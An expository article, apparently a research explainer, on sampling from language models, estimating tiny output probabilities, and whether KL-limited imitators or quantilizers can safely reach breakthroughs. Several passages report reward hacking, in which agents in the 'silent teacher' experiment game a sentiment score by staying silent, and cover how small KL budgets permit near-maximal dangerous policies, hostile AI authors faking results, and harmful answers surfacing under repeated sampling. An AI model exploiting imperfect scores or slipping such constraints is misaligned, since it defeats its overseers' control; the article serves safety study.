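Developers often adjust the probabilities before sampling by dividing every logit by a constant, called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the logits above become 5, 2.5 and 0, and the rarest token's probability rises from one in 22,000 to one in 162. Every token stays possible unless the temperature is zero, in which case the program always takes the most probable token and each prompt has only one possible answer.

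Truncation does remove tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities total at least p. Other rules drop every token below some minimum probability. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) tested these rules on human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports. For five open models, they counted how often each rule would have removed the writer's next token.

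| Truncation rule | Human tokens removed | Model's probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 tokens | 18.8% | 18% |
| Top 50 tokens | 8.1% | 8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 4% |
| Minimum probability 0.0003 | 4.2% | 4% |

These rates compound over a long text. If a rule removes 8% of human tokens, independently at each position, about one in 4,200 human passages of 100 tokens keeps all its tokens. Removals may cluster, which would let more passages through. A truncated model of human writing still probably gives zero probability to most long texts that people have written, though it can usually produce some rewording of them.

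A mask sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. Developers use masks to ban particular words or to force a model to write valid code. A length limit rules out any solution that needs more tokens than it allows.

In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding also gives zero probability to a token whose logit is roughly 100 or more below the highest. The random numbers used for sampling affect tokens with much larger probabilities. A common sampling method adds random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) shows that 32-bit random numbers cap this noise at about 16.6, which removes the rare large values that allow improbable tokens to be picked. By the paper's formula, if there are only two tokens and one is nearly certain, the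 other is picked about 37% as often as it should be when its probability is one in 17 million, and less than 0.01% as often as it should be when its probability is ten times smaller.

The cap badly distorted text from diffusion models, which fill in a blank sequence over many steps. The paper found no notable problem in models that write token by token. *GRAFT* (2026) reports that a standard 32-bit sampler kept 99.3% of the expected probability of rare tokens over 400,000 draws, give or take 1.1 points. This sample is too small to test tokens much rarer than one in a million. At one in 10,000, however, the formula implies almost no distortion.

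### Truncation as "desmoothing"

Developers truncate because sampling from the full distribution can produce nonsense. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) attribute this to how models are trained. At each position, the training penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model that can't identify which tokens are impossible therefore minimizes its penalty by giving all of them a little probability.

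Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture:

P(model) = λ P(true) + (1 − λ) Q

Here P(true) is the real distribution of human text, Q is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Truncation is meant to undo the smoothing by estimating which words have positive probability under P(true). Top-p can estimate this badly. For example, GPT-2 gave the word "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p at 0.95 removed every other continuation. η-sampling removes a token only if its probability is below both a fixed cutoff and a second cutoff that falls when many continuations are plausible. People judged long documents generated with η-sampling to be more plausible than those from earlier methods.

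Researchers keep proposing new cutoffs. *p-less Sampling* (2025) derives one from the whole distribution, with no setting to tune, and *Min-k Sampling* (2026) sets one at a sharp drop in the logits.

The figures from Garcés Arias and colleagues are evidence that the tail of the distribution isn't only Q. If it were, a breakthrough would be in the support for the same reason as any string of gibberish, and its probability would reflect nothing the model had learned. People would also choose tokens from the tail much less often than the model predicts, but the two columns of the table nearly match. The loosest rule removes about 4% of the model's probability and 4.2% of human choices. So, on average, these models are roughly right about how often people write something improbable. The researchers caution that such a match doesn't prove the models accurate. It also gives no evidence about tokens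 with a probability of one in a billion, which contribute almost nothing to the 4%.

### What a thousand-token solution costs

Suppose a solution is 1,000 tokens long. The model gives 990 ordinary tokens a probability of 0.9 each, and it gives the ten key tokens, which carry the new ideas, one in 10,000 each. An ordinary token costs log₂(1/0.9), or 0.152 bits, and a key token costs 13.29 bits:

990 × 0.152 + 10 × 13.29 ≈ 150 + 133 = 283 bits

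The exact text therefore has a probability of about one in 10⁸⁵. But more than half of that improbability comes from phrasing, and the solution set contains every wording of the same ideas. If all the alternatives at the ordinary positions led to equally good solutions, adding up their probabilities would remove the full 150 bits that phrasing contributes. Some alternatives will be mistakes, however. If 1% of the probability at each ordinary position goes to tokens that ruin the argument, the chance of avoiding them at all 990 positions is about one in 21,000, so phrasing still contributes 14 of the 150 bits.

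Rewording does not reduce the 133 bits for the key choices, which correspond to about 10⁴⁰ samples, far more than anyone could draw. A trillion samples would be about enough for a solution with three such choices. Truncation at a minimum probability of 0.0003 removes every key token, which gives the solution zero probability.

The total is so large because each key token is still improbable given the ones before it. Often, though, one idea makes the next easier to see. If the first key token has a probability of one in 10,000 and each of the other nine then has a probability of one half, the key choices add up to only 22 bits, and the model would make all of them about once in 5 million samples. A quantilizer could therefore reach a solution that follows naturally from one unlikely idea, but not a solution of the same length that needs ten unrelated unlikely ideas.

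The number of samples needed also depends on the prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If the same is true of solutions, a better-worded question could help as much as drawing a thousand times more samples.

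### Random smoothing and learned smoothing

Suppose the key tokens had zero probability before any smoothing. The simplest fix is to write uniformly random text 1% of the time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the exact solution then has a probability of 0.01 × (1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, which corresponds to about 16,600 bits. This is blind search, because it doesn't use the model's knowledge. Even if ten different tokens would work equally well at every ordinary position, more than 13,000 bits would remain.

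Adding the randomness one token at a time takes far fewer bits. If 1% of the probability at each position is spread evenly over all tokens, a key token has a probability of one in 10 million, and the model still predicts the ordinary tokens. The ten key choices then take about 233 bits in total.

This assumes that the model still predicts well after an unlikely token, and simple models don't. Hewitt and colleagues took a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the previous four, and smoothed it with the uniform distribution. Its text turned to nonsense as soon as it sampled a token that never followed that context in the training data. Every context containing the new token was also missing from the data, so the next predictions came from the smoothing alone. In the worked example, four random tokens after each key choice would add about 660 bits.

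Neural networks also smooth by similarity. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a network that has seen only "house" in a context but learns that "home" may appear there too. The network represents the two words in similar ways, so seeing one in a context raises the probability of the other there. The same process could raise the probability of a new combination of ideas that resembles familiar ones.

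| Source of the solution's probability | Bits | Average samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text uniformly random, 1% of the time | 16,600 | 10⁵⁰⁰² |
| Each token uniformly random, 1% of the time | 233 | 10⁷⁰ |
| Similarity gives each key token one in 10,000 | 133 | 10⁴⁰ |
| Similarity gives each key token one in 100 | 66 | 10²⁰ |
| Similarity gives each key token one in 10 | 33 | 10¹⁰ |

The first row is for the exact text, and the others count only the key choices. All five models have the solution in their support, but only the last gives it nearly enough probability to use in practice. Whether a solution is usable therefore depends on how the model generalizes, and models can generalize poorly. For instance, the models trained on pre-1931 text wrote new Python programs only when a tiny change to an example was enough. An ideal Bayesian imitator would generalize differently, by favouring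 whatever a short program can produce.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

The probability of one exact text can be computed in a single pass of the model, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the text is a solution, this gives a lower bound on p, the probability of the whole solution set. Adding the probabilities of other wordings is harder. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) does this for near-copies of a target passage. That works for memorized text, but it may miss other proofs of a theorem, because two proofs can have few words in common.

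Most of the other methods use importance sampling. Researchers sample texts from an altered model that produces the rare event more often, then weight each success by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model succeeds once in 100 tries, and each success is ten million times less likely under the original, the estimate is one in a billion. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every text that counts as a success.

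Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating such small probabilities on models with one, two or four layers. The methods estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice on random input strings. To get true values for comparison, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs and picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could then use only 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would find such a token at most occasionally.

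Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods searched for inputs that trigger the token. A second approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the network and estimates the token's probability from the tail, without needing an input that produces the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling. However, Wu and Hilton point out that extrapolation can work where search is infeasible. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output of the hash function SHA-256, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

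*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines how these methods fail. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. The main extrapolation method tends to estimate too high because it treats related quantities as independent. The paper's alternative breaks the rare event into more likely steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. This method was less biased than extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally biased on the two-layer model. Extrapolation could still perform better when underestimates were penalized heavily.

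Those experiments varied the input, whereas a quantilizer samples different answers to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues studied this case by sending each of 313 harmful requests to safety-trained models 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74% at least once under repeated sampling. Safety training had made these answers rare without removing them. The researchers then altered the models' internal activations to make harmful answers more common, and weighted the results to correct for the change. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and overall needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

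Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much smaller probabilities by changing the model's weights. They tested more than 300 events, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. For GPT-2 events below 10⁻⁷, they needed only 128 samples per estimate after training the altered model. On average, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. For events that depend on particular tokens appearing, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training.

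Another approach keeps the original model and chooses which partial texts to continue. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses generation at intervals, copies the promising beginnings and drops some of the common ones, adjusting the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. In one test, a small model wrote a toxic children's story with a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and estimates from the best version of the method averaged 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs. But the spread between runs was larger than the probability, so a single run was unreliable. With the beginnings grouped at random, 91% of runs found no toxic story.

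In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how high the probability of an unwanted answer can get across many prompts. They measured it for 100 to 1,000 prompts, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extended the line to predict the highest value among as many as 90,000 prompts. For specific harmful sentences, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The same approach might be used to estimate how much a quantilizer could gain by trying many versions of a question.

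The smallest probability in any of these checks is 10⁻⁹, while the ten key choices in the worked example have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. The events checked were also easy to recognize, such as a particular word or a harmful reply. For a known solution, importance sampling could still give a rough estimate of the probability. A modern model could write thousands of derivations of general relativity in the language of 1913, and researchers could weight each one by its probability under TypewriterLM. The estimate would probably be too low, because the modern model would miss many wordings that are likely under TypewriterLM.

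If nobody has found a solution, there are no derivations of it to weight. Yang and colleagues' method doesn't need examples, but it needs a signal that improves as a text gets closer to the target, and we may not have one for an undiscovered theory. Activation extrapolation can estimate an event's probability without producing the event, but Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu, have tested it only on single tokens in models with at most four layers.

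## An ideal Bayesian imitator: why it gives probability to acts no human would take

A perfect model of a person would give zero probability to everything that person would never do, but nobody can learn such a model from a finite record. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied an ideal imitator, a model that predicts what a human demonstrator will do next and reasons as well as the rules of probability allow. They proved that when something happens for the first time, the imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour that the demonstrator would never show. Both a solution that no human would produce and a disaster could get probability in this way.

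### Smoothing by program length

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each one is a computer program that takes everything that has happened so far and gives probabilities for the next action. Each program also has a weight, which is the imitator's current probability that this program is the right one. After every action, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the program gave to that action, then rescales the weights to total 1. Its own prediction is a weighted average, called a Bayesian mixture:

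P(next action) = Σ (weight of program) × (probability the program gives the action)

The starting weights follow a scheme that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The list contains every possible program, and a program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations start with more weight.

In familiar situations, data can make the imitator's probability for an action very low. Suppose a clerk never presses a certain button, and the imitator's prior gives equal weight to every pressing frequency. After n chances without a press, the imitator gives a press at the next chance a probability of 1/(n + 2), which is about one in 10,000 after 10,000 chances.

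Data has no such effect on predictions of what the clerk would do in a situation that has never come up. Every program on the list has a modified copy with an added instruction to type the letter "a" forever once the fire alarm first sounds. If the instruction takes 30 bits, the copy starts with 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight, or about a billionth. Until the alarm sounds, both programs make the same predictions, so more data doesn't change the ratio of their weights. When the alarm does sound, the copies together hold about a billionth of the total weight, so the imitator gives the endless typing a probability of at least about one in a billion.

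That is a very high probability for a long text. When random smoothing sampled whole texts uniformly 1% of the time, an exact text of 1,000 tokens took about 16,600 bits. Here the text takes 30 bits whatever its length, because the number of bits depends on the length of the shortest instructions for producing the text, not on how many surprising tokens it contains.

Proofs can have short instructions too. A program could go through all texts in order and print the first valid proof of a given theorem. It would need only the theorem, a proof checker and a loop. If these added 500 bits, the imitator would give the proof a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵⁰, even if the proof were a million pages long and contained nothing a mathematician would think of. That probability is still far too small for sampling to find the proof in practice, and no real computer could finish the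 search.

Actual language models are not ideal imitators. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that neural networks generalize well because they approximate the preference for short programs. But the models trained on pre-1931 text were far from the ideal, as their attempts at Python showed.

### Theorem 1: a small divergence allows a near-maximal score

Cohen and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get a high score. A limit on KL divergence is supposed to keep the system close to the imitator. They assume that the score is imperfect and that nearly maximizing it is dangerous, so the limit has to stop the system from doing so.

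Their Theorem 1 shows that only a fairly tight limit could. Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any target v below the best expected score available, there is a policy that scores above v and whose total KL divergence from the imitator, from then on, is less than

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) bits.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the item in brackets. The published statement divides the sum by log 2, a constant factor that does not affect the argument.

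| Term | Program it measures | Why it may be small |
|---|---|---|
| K(U) | Computes the score U | A score that only adds up rewards takes very little code |
| K(E) | Recognizes the new event | Some new events are easy to describe |
| K(vξ) | Computes v times ξ, the probability the imitator gave to the whole history so far | v can be any number below the maximum, including one that makes the product simple |
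| d | Runs a search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements | It is the same for every score, event and history |

The proof works like the fire alarm example. For each program on the imitator's list, it constructs a longer one that behaves identically until E happens and then searches for a policy scoring above v and follows it. The search uses vξ to tell when it has found one. Let Δ be the extra length, the sum of the four terms. When E happens, the longer programs hold at least about 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. So the log of the density ratio is at most Δ bits, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

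The proof limits the largest density ratio as well as the average, so the result also applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer that ranks whole courses of action and has q = 2^−Δ can choose this policy within its own limit. At Δ = 100, it would need about 10³⁰ samples to find such a policy, more than anyone could draw. A training process that raises probabilities gradually might find one with far fewer.

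Δ covers the system's whole remaining lifetime. Over a million actions, 100 bits averages only 0.0001 bits per action, so a limit that looks strict at each step may permit a complete change of behaviour.

### Why more data barely helps

The formula does not include the amount of training data or anything the demonstrator did. More data helps only by ruling out simple events as choices for E, since E cannot have happened already. To illustrate this, Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life.

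By their Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function is log₂ log₂ log₂ t, which is only about 3 when t is 10⁸⁰ steps.

The event in the proof is the arrival of a particular time step. Step 10¹⁰⁰ is easy to describe, for example, but no machine will last that long. The proposition therefore doesn't show that a simple new event will come soon. As evidence that one will, Cohen and colleagues cite developers of self-driving cars, who have enormous datasets but still keep encountering new road conditions. A system could also copy the imitator until something new happened, without using any of its KL allowance. With a language model there may be no wait, because a question that nobody has asked before is already a new event.

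### Close to the imitator and infinitely far from the demonstrator

A single yes-or-no choice is enough to show Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1. Suppose the demonstrator never presses a button and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The demonstrator's KL divergence from the imitator is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure of prediction. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because the policy sometimes presses the button and the demonstrator never does.

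The two directions of KL divergence penalize different errors. Training an imitator to predict the demonstrator reduces KL(demonstrator, imitator), which heavily penalizes missing something the demonstrator does but hardly penalizes adding a little probability to acts the demonstrator would never take. Safety depends on KL(policy, demonstrator), which that added probability can make infinite.

A quantilizer's cost guarantee has the same gap, because it is relative to the base distribution, which in practice is the imitator. Suppose people never take some action that would cost $10 billion, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a billion. The expected cost from this action is zero for the demonstrator and $10 for the imitator. A quantilizer with q set to one in a million may take the action with a probability of one in a thousand, for an expected cost of $10 million, which the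 guarantee allows.

Smoothing can therefore give a breakthrough some probability, but the human record gives no reason to trust that part of the distribution. In a new situation, an ideal imitator gives extra probability to whatever has a short description, good or bad. If the instructions for a solution take 60 bits and the instructions for a catastrophe take 50, the catastrophe gets about a thousand times more of this probability. The ratio stays the same even though people have always avoided catastrophe, because the programs that cause a catastrophe behave like people until the new event.

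Cohen and colleagues also considered limiting total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. This works even worse than a KL limit. A limit of 1% would let the warehouse system give a 1% probability to the design that no manager would propose, even if it had a perfect model of the managers. With that same model, a KL limit would rule the design out.

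### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether any of this happens with real models, using Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate program scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent learned to maximize the total score over a conversation of 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base distribution for the teacher's lines.

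Developers usually subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of KL divergence. The researchers had trouble tuning this penalty because a strategy with a high enough reward could outweigh it. They instead built a network whose total KL divergence over the conversation could not exceed a set limit. They tried limits of 10 and 20 nats (about 14 and 29 bits), where a nat is a unit based on natural logarithms. They trained three agents with the larger limit and four with the smaller one, then discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

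The agents learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The student's next line was then often empty too, and the scoring program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent did this reliably and also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it did so only some of the time. Most of the divergence came in the first few lines. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

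The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first-named teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total divergence budget the same, the divergence per token halved. Empty lines stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. The researchers concluded that developers should watch total divergence rather than the average per token.

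A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent while a student writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were much further from human teachers than from Mixtral. But this is a guess, since nobody counted such conversations. The experiment also can't show whether Mixtral gave silence this much probability because its uncertainty was justified or because it models conversations badly.

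Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether near-maximal policies are simple because they are near-maximal, which is one step of the theory. In their experiment, silence scored well and happened to be simple. The experiment is also weak evidence about breakthroughs. It shows that 14 to 29 bits are enough for a simple, repetitive behaviour that people rarely show, but a breakthrough may need many separate unlikely choices.

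Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) presented the work at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and there seems to be no published replication. One commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a post about the paper on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that staying close to human behaviour works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. The commenter thought rewards can extend further than behaviour. A person could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps nobody would have thought of taking.

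Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier while still looking normal to people. The commenter suggested checking whether a text looks normal in summary as well as token by token, which might catch a conversation in which one side never speaks.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, from the earlier paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps only the more plausible programs. A program stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the programs ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these programs assigns to it. These minimums usually total less than 1, and with the remaining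 probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

As long as the correct program is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. It therefore gives zero probability to anything the demonstrator would never do, and so does any policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator. The chance that the correct program ever drops out is at most α divided by its starting weight.

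Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried this on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator considered 531,441 models of how the agent chooses. For one combination of restaurant features, the models it kept after 1,000 steps gave probabilities from 11% to 44%, so it used the lowest, 11%. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

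They also proved that the requests become rarer over time. If you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results, the expected total is finite even over an infinite future. The bound is very loose. With the travel agent's settings and equal starting weights, it comes to about 10⁵⁰, while the total over 32,768 steps can't be more than 32,768. The method also has no practical version for language models. It assumes that the correct program is on the list, and α has to be smaller than that program's starting weight. A program that described a person accurately might take millions of bits, which would make α extremely small unless the imitator first learned from a long record.

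This imitator excludes every solution that the demonstrator would never find. It may also exclude some that the demonstrator would find occasionally, because the minimum is zero if even one plausible program gives a solution zero probability. The imitator can still ask the demonstrator in that case, but a person with a one-in-a-million chance of having the idea is unlikely to have it when asked. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman intelligence, and they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance.

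An alternative to imitating people is to be cautious about outcomes. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a system that maximizes reward under pessimistic assumptions and turns to a human mentor when uncertain. They argue informally that it could do much better than some mentors, while an imitator would mostly act like its mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify this idea. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall to a large negative number, −L. It hands control to a mentor whenever it expects an average future reward of −1 or less. If L is a million, a roughly two-in-a-million chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover.

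The agent has a reason to expect disaster from any new event, because its list includes programs in which that event leads to −L forever. These resemble the programs behind Theorem 1, but here they make the agent cautious. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the agent does not cause an event E until a mentor has done so.

They admit that this also blocks good events, including any achievement that takes more ability than the mentors have. The first valid proof of a famous conjecture could be one of them. The proof may be long and complicated, but the event "someone has now written a valid proof of this conjecture" is simple to define, so with a large enough L, the agent could not be the first to write one.

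### When the prediction is too accurate

In familiar situations, a good imitator can have the opposite problem. Given enough data about one person, it may predict a single action with near certainty, leaving a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. In the warehouse example, the heat pump had a probability of 0.04, so q = 0.08 gave it an even chance of being chosen. A predictor with enough data about the manager might give it a probability of one in a million. An even chance would then require q to be two in a million, which is about 19 bits of selection instead of fewer than 4.

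A less accurate model would spread its probability more widely, but the spread would reflect the model's inaccuracy more than the manager's range of ideas. People often fail to take a good option because it didn't occur to them, rather than because they rejected it. A designer could therefore predict what the manager would do under many slightly different conditions, such as with the options listed in another order, in a warmer room, or just after thinking of a random word. Combining these predictions gives a wider base distribution that is still made of the manager's own choices.

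Some of these changes would make the choices worse, as when someone decides whether to wear a jacket based on the wrong temperature. Small changes of mood or attention can bring out ideas a person was close to having, but they are unlikely to produce a theory that needs years of preparation.

### Authors who are not human

A model of everything on the internet has a much wider base distribution, but not all of the text in it was written by people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would most likely have been exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. An accurate model of text must reflect this, so asking it for better work makes it more likely to predict an AI author.

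Suppose a model initially thinks that 1% of the texts answering some question come from an AI. Suppose also that an AI's text contains a breakthrough one time in a thousand, and a person's text one time in a billion. Among texts that contain the breakthrough, AI authors outnumber people by about 10,000 to 1. The model gives the breakthrough a usable probability of about one in 100,000, but nearly all of that probability comes from predictions of AIs. A quantilizer that selected for the breakthrough would nearly always choose a text that imitates an AI.

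That is dangerous if the AI it imitates is hostile. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this limits how improbable a result we can safely request. Suppose the model gives a one-in-a-million probability that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would fake whatever we ask for. If a genuine result is less likely than that, what we get is more likely to be a fake. If such an AI would fake that particular result only one time in a thousand, the limit drops to one in a billion. These limits correspond to about 20 and 30 bits of selection.

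Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to lower the floor. Training only on text from before powerful AI existed would help, but it would greatly reduce the available data. Developers could also ask for predictions about a world in which a disaster had destroyed computer chip factories. This works only if the disaster is more probable than the hostile AI.

Another option is to accept only proofs that a computer can check, whoever the predicted author is. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because few of the things people want from AI can be given as such proofs, and a hostile author might still influence anyone who read the output. They conclude that careful prompting might safely get a model to do anything that some conceivable group of humans could do, but that a model asked for anything beyond that would almost certainly be predicting an AI.

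## Move 37 in Go: a strong move with a measured probability under a human-like model

In Go, researchers had a working model of human play and could calculate how likely a person was to choose one famous move. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the opponent. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought move 37 of the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, that stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

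### Human games, self-play and search

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui five months before the Lee match. A later version played Lee, so some details may differ.

DeepMind trained the first network to imitate people, using 28.4 million positions from games between highly ranked players on an online server. For each position, the network used the softmax function to give a probability to every legal move. On a million other positions, its most probable move was the one the person had played 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

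A copy of this network then played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Silver and colleagues used it to generate 30 million more games, took one position from each, and trained a third network to estimate who would win from a given position.

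During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a search that simulated possible continuations. At each step of a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

estimated value + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the imitator's probability for the move, and c is a constant that Silver and colleagues set to 5. After the last simulation, AlphaGo played the most visited move.

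The human-like prior therefore decided which moves the search tried first. If all moves have the same estimated value, a move with P of one in 10,000 gets its first visit after about 10,000 simulations. If the leading move's value is 0.1 higher, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the first visit takes at least 40,000. After that, if the move gets good results, it can gain more visits until the program chooses it, however small P was. The search has no equivalent of a quantilizer's 1/q cap. The lack of a cap did no harm in Go, because winning is the whole goal and the score measures it completely.

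The search worked better with the imitator's probabilities than with those of the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people pick from a variety of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

### A probability of one in 10,000

Just after the match, Google wrote that, based on its data, move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page repeats the figure. Neither source explains the calculation, but *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* attributes the estimate to AlphaGo itself, so it probably came from AlphaGo's network that imitated human players.

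A probability of one in 10,000 corresponds to 13.3 bits of surprisal. A quantilizer whose score ranked move 37 first would always choose it at q = 0.0001 and half the time at q = 0.0002. The move was in the support and also well within practical reach, because drawing 10,000 samples from a small network takes little computation.

The move was also less probable under the human-like model than under random play. With 36 stones on the board, there were about 325 empty points, so a player choosing at random would pick this one with about 30 times its probability under the model. Strong players had learned to avoid such moves. Crude smoothing, such as playing at random 10% of the time, would have raised the probability of move 37 to about one in 2,500. But a player who made random moves that often would lose most games against strong opponents.

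Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google, and it led to AlphaGo's only defeat. Moves this improbable are not rare in human play. If 200 of the legal moves in a position each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a person should play one of them about once in 50 turns. Most of those moves will be bad, but Lee found one of the few good ones.

The figure depends on how accurately the model estimates the probability of moves far down its list, and the 57% match rate tests only its first choice. A million test positions would be enough to check such estimates on average, since people should have played moves of this kind up to about 20,000 times. Even if the estimates were accurate on average, the estimate for one unusual position could be far off.

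### From one move to a whole game

Probabilities multiply over the moves of a game, as they do over the tokens of a text, so the probability of matching a whole game shrinks quickly even when a model predicts individual moves well. The Maia series of human-like chess models, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, illustrates this. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third generation of Maia and compared it with earlier systems on 884,049 positions from online games. The last column below gives the chance that a model's first choice matches all 40 of one player's moves, assuming the matches are independent.

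| Model | Human moves matched | All 40 moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 1 in 310 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 1 in 230 billion |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 1 in 63 billion |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 1 in 13 billion |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 1 in 5.4 billion |

Even the best of these models would almost never predict every move of an ordinary game, partly because people are inconsistent. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the same amateur won't always make the same move in the same position, which keeps the highest possible match rate far below 100%.

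Models predict moves better when they have more information about the player's situation. *Otter* (2026) reports a match rate of 55.2% for a model that uses clock times and earlier moves, compared with 47.6% for a version that gets only the position. Strong players are easier to predict than weak ones. In *Matilda* (2026), the largest Maia-3 model matched 52% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61% by players rated 2500 to 2800.

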